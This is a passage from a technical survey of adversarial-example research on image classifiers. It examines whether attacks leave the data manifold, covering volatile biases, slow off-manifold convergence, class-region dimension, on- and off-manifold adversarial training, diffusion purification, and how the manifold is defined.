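Haldar and colleagues model the data as q labeled clusters. Each point has a k-dimensional signal that identifies its cluster. A fixed map places the signal in d-dimensional space, and every point in a cluster then receives the same random offset, whose coordinates have variance τ². The offsets extend into directions that the signal does not use, so the normal weights do receive gradients. Haldar and colleagues call the resulting weights "volatile biases" because, on clean data, these weights only add a constant for each cluster.

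They assume that training has converged, and prove that the network classifies typical new points correctly but has adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. With g = d − k for the dimension gap and c for the share of clusters in the smaller class, an off-manifold perturbation z exists with

$$\|z\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{k}{c\sqrt{q\,g\,\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \|z\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right).$$

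The assumptions limit τ² to roughly k/d. If τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the ℓ2 bound levels off as the gap grows, while the ℓ∞ bound goes to zero.

Much of the paper's main result, which is in the ℓ∞ norm, follows from the choice of norm. A perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length that spreads evenly over four times as many pixels changes each pixel half as much. In the ℓ2 norm, the bound for on-manifold attacks is comparable to the off-manifold bound or slightly smaller. The ℓ∞ advantage also disappeared in the paper's simulations, where a random map had spread the signal over all the coordinates, so the size of the on-manifold attack approached zero too.

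The model also makes the distinction between used and unused directions less clear. The off-manifold attack moves along the sum of one class's cluster offsets minus the sum of the other's. Each cluster keeps its offset on new data, so this direction predicts the label, making it what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature. The network in this theorem has therefore learned from a faint pattern, unlike the one in Melamed's theorem, which has learned nothing in the normal directions.

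The assumptions are restrictive for images too. The number of clusters must be below about a tenth of the intrinsic dimension. An intrinsic dimension of 26, the top of Pope's range for CIFAR-10, would allow at most two clusters, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

### Grey borders and larger photographs

In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, Haldar and colleagues raised the ambient dimension and measured the attack strength needed to cut accuracy to 10%. Off-manifold attacks needed smaller ℓ2 perturbations as the ambient dimension rose. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This fits their model, where the offsets cause training to change the weights in the normal directions.

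They then put grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds dimensions without changing the distance between any two images. With wider borders, a convolutional network became easier to fool with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, though the size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool it eventually levelled off. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern under ℓ∞ attacks. These results are evidence that codimension has an effect, but they don't show why. A constant border leaves many combinations of weights untrained, so the initial weights that remain could also explain the results.

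In a test closer to ordinary practice, the group trained ResNet18 networks on photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions and reached about 99% accuracy at each.

| Pixels a side | Ambient dimension d | Estimated intrinsic dimension k |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 |

At the same ℓ∞ budget, the networks were more vulnerable at higher resolution. Unlike an enlarged MNIST digit, a photograph gains real detail at higher resolution, but neighbour-based estimates of k mostly miss such small variations. A fixed ℓ∞ budget also allows an ℓ2 change five times as long at 320 pixels a side as at 64, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the dimension gap from that of the larger total change.

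### Directions the network learns slowly

Most directions in real data have a little variance, so their weights do move, but slowly. Suppose that the weight in some direction is off by an amount e, and that the data have variance σ² there. Near the best solution, the curvature of the loss is roughly proportional to σ², so one step of gradient descent changes the error to

$$e_{\text{new}}\approx(1-\alpha\sigma^2)\,e .$$

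The step size α can't be much larger than 1/σ²_on, where σ²_on is the variance in the widest directions, or training becomes unstable. In a direction with variance σ²_off, each step therefore removes only a share (σ_off/σ_on)² of the error, and the number of steps needed grows as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\right)^{2} .$$

If σ_on is 50 times σ_off, the factor is 2,500, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 5,800 steps. If σ_off is zero, the weight never changes. Melamed's group studied this case.

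Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that this slowness causes vulnerability when the classes overlap along the manifold. In their earlier example, wing length separates most birds from insects, and the network needs the beak for the rest. A first version of the paper, from 2024, calculates that the loss would then drop quickly to a floor of about ν·log 2, where ν measures the overlap, because a classifier that relies on wing length alone can only guess in the overlapping region. With ν = 0.01, the floor is about 0.007. A developer could easily conclude from such a low loss that training had finished, although the network had barely learned to use the beak.

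They propose training for much longer or using a second-order optimizer, which divides the gradient by the curvature and so takes larger steps in directions with little variance.

Fully learning the slow direction helps only if the classes are far enough apart in it. A beak is either there or not, which could leave a wide gap. In the earlier example of an obvious shape and a faint texture, the textures of the two classes differ by only 0.04, and the attacker can shift the texture by 0.05. Fully learning this texture would give it a large weight and make the network easier to attack.

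### Robustness from ordinary training

The first version of the paper tested long training without adversarial examples. It used Adam, a standard first-order optimizer, and Adam combined with KFAC, an approximate second-order method. The networks reached almost zero training loss on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST after about ten epochs (passes through the data), but training continued for up to 1,000 epochs, or 4,000 on CIFAR-10.

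| Dataset | Optimizer | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 8/255 | about 60% |

These numbers are unusually high for ordinary training. Mądry's group had measured 3.5% on MNIST at the same budget, and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 0%. Networks with batch normalization did not improve, no matter how long they trained.

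*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports a similar effect called "delayed robustness". In one experiment, resistance to PGD appeared after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. The effect also appeared in a ResNet18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10.

Both sets of results rely on PGD, which can fail on a network with near-zero loss. If the correct class leads by a score margin z, the gradient that PGD follows contains a factor of about e^(−z). PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small factor is not a problem. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, the factor rounds to zero at a margin of roughly 100, and the attack has no direction to follow. Training for thousands of epochs after the loss is almost zero gives the margin time to grow. Adam may speed up this growth because it enlarges the steps when gradients are small.

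*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found such an effect in overconfident text classifiers. Dividing all of a model's scores by a suitable constant leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the gradients usable again. This correction significantly reduced the measured robustness of the overconfident models.

The batch normalization result has more than one possible explanation. Haldar and colleagues attribute it to the margin these networks learn, which is uniform across training points instead of as wide as possible. But batch normalization also rescales a network's internal values, which may keep its scores from growing so large. PGD would then keep working on these networks and fail on the others, producing the same results.

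The published version keeps the claims about long training, second-order optimizers and batch normalization, but its PGD figures are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and possibly very loose ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests testing how much accuracy drops under a stronger attack, since a truly robust model should lose little. These networks could be tested with AutoAttack, with PGD after dividing the scores by a constant, or with an attack that needs no gradients. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60%, that would be strong evidence that incomplete training causes much of the weakness. If it fell to near zero, the theorems would still hold for the simple models they cover, but long training would have made the network harder to test instead of more robust.

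### Measuring the regions a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues provide evidence from trained networks. They measured class regions, the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. They started each sample as noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and took gradient steps towards the class. After each step, they clipped any pixel value that had left this range.

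They collect up to a million such images and compute the participation ratio, the variance-based measure of dimension. They also study ImageNet classifiers, using an 80% threshold, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

| Network | Input dimension | Class region | Photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
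| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The samples from the ordinary networks look like noise to a person. In CLIP, the region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". The CLIP regions don't contain typical photographs, because Salvatore's group required a similarity score of 0.6 and a matching photograph usually scores about 0.3.

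A participation ratio of 3,060 doesn't show much about the shape of the region, because a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063.

### The ellipsoid formula

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an n-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point in pixel space. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

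$$\frac{d-n}{6}+\max\!\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac n6}-R\right\}^2 ,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because each pixel value has variance 1/12, so the difference between two independent values has variance 1/6. The first term is the distance in the directions the ellipsoid does not extend into. The second is the remaining distance within its own directions, if the point lies beyond its edge.

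For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 when n is small. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, the paper gives about 50, while the formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation allowed under the usual limit of 8/255. The model shows how distance can shrink as dimension rises, but it doesn't by itself produce adversarial examples as close as real ones.

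The formula also shows that the distance depends on the region's size as well as its dimension. If R is close to zero, even a full-dimensional ellipsoid has an expected squared distance of about 512, the same as a single point.

### Correlation across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared dimension with robust accuracy across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They also found that random points lie farther from lower-dimensional regions. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sampled image rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

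The two tests aren't independent, because both use the same paths from noise to a confident answer. The starting noise has a total variance of 256, so a path with a squared length of 600 can replace most of it with patterns that the network associates with the class. A path with a squared length near zero hardly changes the noise. Long paths and low-dimensional samples therefore tend to occur together, even if dimension doesn't contribute to robustness.

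The group also started paths from photographs instead of noise. Networks that were far from the noise were also far from the photographs, so the distances are relevant to attacks on real images. But this check doesn't separate distance from dimension.

The samples contain some information beyond path length. In one of the most robust networks, the deer, dog and horse regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like the animals. Low-dimensional regions therefore seem more likely to contain patterns that people recognize, at least in the most robust networks.

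*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that shares two authors with Salvatore's, found the opposite relationship for another kind of robustness. To measure a class region, Fort and colleagues took a random flat slice of pixel space through a photograph of a different class, then searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat subspaces generally meet when their dimensions add up to at least d, the dimension of pixel space, so the dimension of the smallest slice in which the search succeeds estimates the region's codimension.

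On CIFAR-10, this method also gave dimensions above 3,000 for well-trained networks. Networks that were more robust to Gaussian noise and to 15 common kinds of image damage had higher-dimensional regions. More training data raised the dimension, and training on shuffled labels lowered it. Averaging several networks lowered the dimension but improved accuracy.

The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, on different networks and with different estimators, so their results can both be correct. Together they rule out the general claim that lower dimension makes a network more robust. Adversarial training may lower the dimension as a side effect, but none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional regions. A more direct test would train networks that differ only in a penalty on the dimension of their class regions, then measure their robustness with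 attacks that are not used to measure the dimension.

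## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the other?

If on-manifold and off-manifold errors are separate failures, training that reduces one should not reduce the other. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training four networks on each dataset: one on clean images, one on pixel attacks, one on latent-space attacks and one on both kinds of attack. They then ran both attacks against every network. Their generator was a conditional VAE, which receives the class label along with the latent code. The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked test images.

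| Dataset | Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent-space attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent-space attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
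| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Each kind of training protects mainly against its own attack. On CIFAR-10, pixel training raised accuracy under the latent-space attack by only 5 percentage points, and latent-space training slightly lowered accuracy under the pixel attack. Joint training did about as well against each attack as a network trained against that attack alone, so a network can have both kinds of protection with little loss of either. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, at lower accuracies.

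These numbers support comparisons down a column, where the attack stays the same, but not across a row. The latent-space attacks had no limit on pixel change, so the gap between 8.51% and 50.18% doesn't show that on-manifold attacks are the greater threat.

One MNIST result also suggests a problem with the generator. The network trained on latent-space attacks scored 99.66% against a one-step version of the attack, higher than its accuracy on clean digits. The decoder is given the true label, so it may generate attacked digits that look more typical than the originals, and the network may have learned to recognize the decoder's outputs. If so, the 96.78% overstates how well the network resists on-manifold changes to real digits.

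The lack of transfer between the two defences is weaker evidence for separate failures than it seems, because adversarial training often fails against attacks it did not include, even when both attacks work in pixel space. Mądry's MNIST network, for example, resisted ℓ∞ attacks much better than ℓ2 ones. A stricter test would give both attacks the same pixel budget. Xiao's group came close to this by training on eigenspace attacks. On CIFAR-100, training along the 3,000 axes with the least variance gave 42.89% accuracy under an unconstrained attack, close to the 43.92% reported for ordinary adversarial training (the paper's appendix gives a different baseline, 24.60%). Training on the 72 axes with the most variance was apparently unnecessary, but 3,000 axes are nearly the whole space, so this result is little evidence about the manifold.

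### Training on both sides of a known manifold

Xiao's paper also lists results for ImageNet, but it takes them from an earlier experiment, so they are not a separate replication. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, ran that experiment on images that lie exactly on a known manifold. They built the dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, as follows:

1. Select 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes.
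2. Train a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that produces sharp and varied images, on the training photographs.
3. For each photograph, search for the code whose generated image looks most like it. The search compares both the pixels and the features that a trained network extracts.
4. Use the generated image in place of the photograph, and keep the photograph's label.

The generator G produced every image in the dataset, so a latent-space attack can start from an image's exact latent code, with no reconstruction error. The set of possible images is therefore known, but not the true boundary between the classes within it.

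Dual manifold adversarial training adds the losses from the two attacks:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(G(z)+\delta;w),y)+\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L(f(G(z+\zeta);w),y)\Big].$$

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a pixel budget of 4/255 and a latent budget of 0.02. Both test attacks took 50 steps.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent-space attack |
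|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent-space attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent-space attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

The separation is as clear here as on CIFAR-10, and it can't be the result of a poor generator. But weak attacks can hide it. Against a one-step pixel attack, the network trained on five-step latent-space attacks scored 21.68%, compared with 2.59% after ordinary training. Against a 50-step attack, this advantage almost disappeared.

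Lin and colleagues also tried seven attacks that none of the networks had trained on. These attacks add artificial fog, snow or striped "Gabor" noise, stretch the image, exploit JPEG compression or use a different norm.

| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent-space training, five steps | Dual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic stretching | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
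| Gabor noise | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| ℓ2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| ℓ1 | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

Dual training did best on all seven. It was also 4.65 percentage points more accurate than pixel training on clean images, which could account for most of the gains against snow, stretching and JPEG, but the gains against fog and ℓ2 attacks are too large to explain this way. The ℓ2 result is hard to reconcile with a strict separation, because an ℓ2 attack can leave the manifold. Latent-space training alone did little against this attack, yet combining it with pixel training added more than 9 points.

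The advantage is less consistent with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Adding latent-space attacks to TRADES raised accuracy under fog from 18.14% to 30.64%, but lowered it slightly under snow and Gabor noise and by 3.5 points under the pixel attack.

### When on-manifold training improves clean accuracy

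Latent-space training raised clean accuracy on On-Manifold ImageNet by 3 to 6 points. In Xiao's experiments it made almost no difference on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Weak generators probably explain most of this, as they may for Stutz's results on clothes and faces. Eigenspace training, which needs no generator, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On-Manifold ImageNet favours latent-space training because its test images come from the same generator as the attacks. Lin's group therefore also tested the networks on the original photographs. The ordinary network scored 67.21%, while the two trained on latent-space attacks scored 79.15% (one step) and 73.88% (five steps), so the gain carries over to real images. But all these networks had trained on generated images, and the paper gives no result for one trained on the photographs. On-manifold training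 may partly have made up for accuracy lost by training on generated images instead of photographs.

The one-step and five-step results also bear on the claim that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization. Five-step training gave better accuracy under the latent-space attack than one-step training, but worse accuracy on clean images. If robustness and generalization were the same, both accuracies should have risen together. One possible reason they didn't is that the stronger attack pushes more images across a true class boundary. This could happen because Lin's group used one generator for all ten classes, and nothing in the training objective keeps the original label correct.

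### Moving images back to the manifold

Defences such as PixelDefend clean each image before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. If attacks work by moving images off the manifold, projecting an attacked image back onto it should undo the attack, but should not remove changes along the manifold.

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) explicitly assumed that real images lie near the output set of a GAN's generator and that attacked images lie farther away. The defence searches for the generated image closest to each input, using 200 steps of gradient descent from ten random starting codes. Under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, this raised one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8%. In another test, accuracy under attack fell when the search ran for too many steps, because the generator reproduced parts of the perturbation. The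 generator's output set therefore doesn't exclude everything an attacker adds. Attacks designed for specific defences later broke many of these early methods.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) revived the idea with DiffPure, which adds random noise to the attacked image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoiser should rebuild a natural image from what remains. This requires enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the object in the picture.

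Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows. But the same is true of any two distributions, including those of cat and dog images, so the theorem doesn't show that noise removes attacks in particular. Their second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, so it doesn't guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the original.

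Measurements show that purification usually doesn't return an attacked image to its clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured the ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals before and after purification. The average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the original input and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

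This rules out a simple projection. On a flat manifold, moving to the nearest point removes the normal part of a perturbation and can't increase its length. A diffusion purifier also adds noise, which moves the image to a different place on the manifold. When Liu and Wei purified the same image many times with new noise each time, the results were typically a distance of 3.28 from their average. When they fixed the noise and varied the input within a radius of 1.00, the outputs stayed within a radius of about 0.24.

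The added noise also makes the defence hard to test, because an attacker who computes a gradient for one random draw faces a different one at test time. Liu and Wei compared attackers with different knowledge of this randomness.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Computes gradients with new noise each time | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Averages gradients over many draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
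| Knows the exact noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The last row assumes that the attacker knows the exact noise, which a real attacker might not, so it may understate the protection in practice. But it is the most relevant row for testing the off-manifold view, because if purification worked by removing the perturbation, it should still work when the attacker knows the noise. Most of the apparent robustness instead came from how hard it was for the attacker to find the right direction. Even the averaged attack had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the attack made for the exact noise.

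The ImageNet figure may still be too high because it relies on the approximation that the purifier hardly changes the image, which Athalye's group also used against PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this approximation suits blurring and JPEG compression but not diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images substantially. Sampling error is a smaller concern. Strong attacks on purifiers are so slow that papers such as *Divide and Conquer* (2025) test only 512 images. The resulting standard error of about 2 percentage points could affect the ranking of similar defences, but it is small compared with a fall from 72% to 24%.

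### What purification removes

Some protection remained even when the attacker knew the noise, which Liu and Wei attribute to compression. With the noise fixed, the CIFAR-10 purifier shrank small random perturbations to 23.1% of their length on average, so a pixel budget of 8/255 behaves roughly like one of 1.8/255. They used the size of the attack that each image could withstand without purification to predict 26.0% accuracy, and measured 23.7%. For two other ways of running the diffusion model, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6% and measured 34.9% and 10.9%.

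In a Gaussian model, the compression is strongest off the manifold. Suppose the purifier follows the score in steps of size h. Along an axis with variance λ, each step multiplies a perturbation by

$$1-\frac{h}{\lambda}.$$

With h = 0.01, ten steps leave 90% of a perturbation along an axis with variance 1, but only 0.1% along an axis with variance 0.02. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in a real diffusion model, where a random perturbation shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as if the off-manifold part disappeared first. But they define off-manifold directions as those in which the model's score pulls back most strongly, so the finding that the model compresses off-manifold perturbations most follows partly from the definition.

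The amount by which the purifier shrinks a random perturbation gives a rough independent check on the manifold's dimension. An exact projection onto a flat k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space would leave the perturbation with about √(k/d) of its length, which is 9% for CIFAR-10 with k = 26. The measured 23.1% would require about 164 dimensions. Either the purifier leaves some of the off-manifold part, or its manifold has many more dimensions than the neighbour-based estimates indicate.

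The other prediction is that purification should fail against on-manifold changes. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) suggested that examples made by generative models might defeat defences such as Defense-GAN. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's accuracy was 95.42% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 21.56% against AdvDiff, an attack that generates its examples with a diffusion model. This fits the prediction, although generated images don't have to stay within a pixel budget or keep their true label.

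### Gradients that look like the data

Adversarial training also changes which directions a network responds to. The gradient of an ordinary network's output with respect to the pixels looks like noise, but after adversarial training it often shows the outline of the object.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training confining the gradient to the image manifold. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then passed each attacked image through a VAE-GAN and measured how far the reconstruction was from the input. The distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks, and it shrank further as the training attacks became stronger.

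The attacks in this measurement were very large, with an ℓ2 length of 12 on images with pixel values from −1 to 1, or 6 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the longest perturbation that the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows. Kim's group also dropped failed attacks, so the results describe only successful ones. A VAE-GAN reproduces broad patterns more easily than fine ones, so a smaller distance may partly reflect smoother perturbations.

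They also tested whether the gradients identify the pixels that matter. They replaced the pixels ranked highest by gradient with a constant value, retrained a network on the altered images and measured the loss in accuracy. Stronger adversarial training generally gave better rankings but lowered test accuracy.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the gradient's direction to robustness with a theorem. Let P⊥ keep only the part of a vector that is normal to the manifold, and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then

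$$\frac{\|P^{\perp}\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}=\lim_{\sigma\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P^{\perp}u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

The left side is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold, and the right side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from off-manifold noise. They are equal because a small input change u changes the output by about ∇f·u. The theorem therefore describes one property in two ways and doesn't explain why training would produce it.

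Srinivas and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective. If a penalty discourages large gradients in every direction, reducing the gradient along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart, while reducing it off the manifold doesn't affect classification if the data never vary there. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks. The argument also weakens if a low-variance direction contains a useful feature, such as the faint texture in the earlier example, because ignoring that feature lowers accuracy.

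To test this on CIFAR-10, they estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder and added random perturbations of a fixed size along it or at right angles to it. They trained ResNet18 networks with different methods and strengths of robust training, and found three regimes:

- With weak robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise.
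- With moderate training, the off-manifold response fell below the on-manifold response, which had hardly changed. The gradients of these networks looked most like the score of a diffusion model.
- With excessive training, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

The gradient can lie mostly off the manifold even when the off-manifold response is lower. A random off-manifold perturbation spreads its length over 2,944 directions, and an on-manifold one over only 128. If the two cause equal responses, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold, the same share as for a random vector. For half of it to be on the manifold, the off-manifold response would have to be nearly five times smaller than the on-manifold one.

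The perturbations were also random, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to attacks. Still, the moderate regime fits the cross-tests, in which pixel training left networks almost as vulnerable to latent-space attacks as before. The excessive regime seems to conflict with Lin's finding that on-manifold training can raise accuracy, but the two methods constrain the classifier differently. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the manifold, so suppressing its response in every tangent direction eventually lowers accuracy. On-manifold adversarial training aims to keep the answer the same only where the true label stays the same.

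## Does the answer depend on how the manifold is defined?

Researchers who disagree about whether adversarial examples leave the manifold often mean different sets of images by "manifold". At least five definitions are in use, and the same altered image can be on the manifold under one and off it under another.

### Five definitions and two test cases

- The manifold is the support of the data distribution, meaning the smallest closed set that contains a random image with probability 1. Stutz and colleagues rely on this definition when they argue that an image with altered background pixels has "zero probability".
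- The manifold is the region where the probability density exceeds some threshold. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, defines it this way. PixelDefend's test, which ranks images by likelihood, works similarly.
- The manifold is the set of images that a generator can produce. Xiao and colleagues use this definition for their latent-space attacks, and Defense-GAN uses it for its projection.
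- The manifold consists of the directions in which the data vary most. Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with two normally distributed features. If their variances are equal, the data form a disk, and as one variance shrinks towards zero, the disk becomes a line.
- The manifold is the set of images that a person would accept as natural. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues appeal to this idea when they imagine drawing random pixel patterns until someone recognizes a natural image.

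Two small changes to images show how much the definition of the manifold matters. One is brightening some pixels in the black margin of a handwritten digit by one or two steps out of 255. The other is sensor noise, the small random error a camera adds to every pixel of a photograph.

| Definition | Faint noise on a digit's margin | Sensor noise in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Off, if these pixels never vary in the data | On, if the dataset's photographs contain such noise |
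| High density | Depends on the threshold | On, if the threshold is low enough to include most photographs |
| Generator output | Off, if the generator always draws a black margin | Usually off, because a short code can't store a random value for every pixel |
| High variance | Off | Mostly off, because most directions vary little |
| Human judgement | On | On |

Compression artefacts behave like sensor noise. They belong to the support if the dataset contains compressed photographs, but a generator may not reproduce them.

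Some researchers deliberately define the manifold so that natural noise lies off it. *MAD* (Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria, 2025) treats this noise as small variation in off-manifold directions and modifies a diffusion model's sampling to remove it from the generated images. This definition suits the paper's aim of producing clean images from noisy training data, but it also means that almost every real photograph is slightly off the manifold, even without an adversarial perturbation.

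The variance definition can also conflict with the support definition. In Haldar's example of birds and insects, the beak counts as an off-manifold feature, even though real animals differ in it.

The answer can even depend on the classification task. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from a "signal manifold", which keeps only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. If a photograph's background doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs, swapping it for another real background moves the image along the data manifold but leaves the signal unchanged. They prove that the gradient of the most accurate possible classifier lies on the signal manifold. Their definition selects individual pixels, so it fails when every part of the image helps predict the label, which they say is the case for ordinary MNIST digits.

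### How thick is the manifold?

The support definition has a serious problem with noise. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, model an observed image as a clean image on a manifold M plus a random noise vector. The density at a point x is then

$$p(x)=\int_M \nu(x-x_0)\,p_M(x_0)\,dx_0 ,$$

where p_M is the density of clean images along M and ν is the density of the noise. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so p is positive everywhere too. The support becomes the whole of pixel space, and strictly speaking no image is off the manifold, not even television static. Noise with a maximum size does not restore the low-dimensional set either. If it can point in every direction, it turns the manifold into a tube with the full ambient dimension.

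Digital storage causes the opposite problem. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the support is a finite set of isolated points. Such a set has dimension zero and no tangent directions, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note. To speak of directions along the manifold, one has to treat pixel values as continuous and ignore at least some of the noise.

The natural compromise is to give the manifold a thickness, but the choice of thickness then determines the answer. In the next table, the perturbation is the longest that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows (ℓ2 length 1.74), and the thickness is the typical distance between a noisy image and its clean version.

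| What sets the thickness | Typical distance | Is the attack inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 brightness levels | 0.06 | No |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 2/255 | 0.43 | No |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 1.74 | Borderline |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.54 | Yes |

Kindermans and Staats changed whether attacked images counted as on-manifold by training a network on noisy versions of their drawn curves. They describe the noise as inflating the manifold "like a balloon" so that it included those images.

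On that inflated manifold, PGD still fooled the network much more often than random noise of the same length did, although Kindermans and Staats note that both kinds of altered image are equally likely. Distance from the manifold therefore can't fully explain an attack's success, and the direction of the perturbation also matters.

### Choosing a density threshold

Another way to set the thickness is with a density threshold. Diffusion models add noise, which makes the density positive everywhere, so *Temporal Alignment Guidance* defines the manifold at each noise level as the region where the density is at least some positive number, which it does not specify.

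Jang's group prove that a suitable threshold exists if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise. The region above this threshold contains all of the clean manifold, and none of its connected pieces contains two classes. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their condition works out to a distance between classes greater than

$$2\sqrt{r^2+2\sigma^2\log(1/\omega)} .$$

Here r is a radius we can choose, and ω is the smallest chance, over all points on the manifold, that a random clean image falls within r of the point. With σ = 0.1, r = 0.5 and ω of one in a million, the classes must be more than 1.45 apart.

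In high dimensions, however, a region that contains the clean manifold can exclude nearly all the observed data. In this example, the region extends at most 0.73 from the manifold, while a CIFAR-10 image with this much noise is typically about 5.5 away. Including such images would require a threshold roughly 10^660 times lower than the density on a flat manifold. The classes would then have to be about 11 apart to remain separate under the same condition. If the classes touch, as some handwritten 1s and 7s do, no threshold meets the condition.

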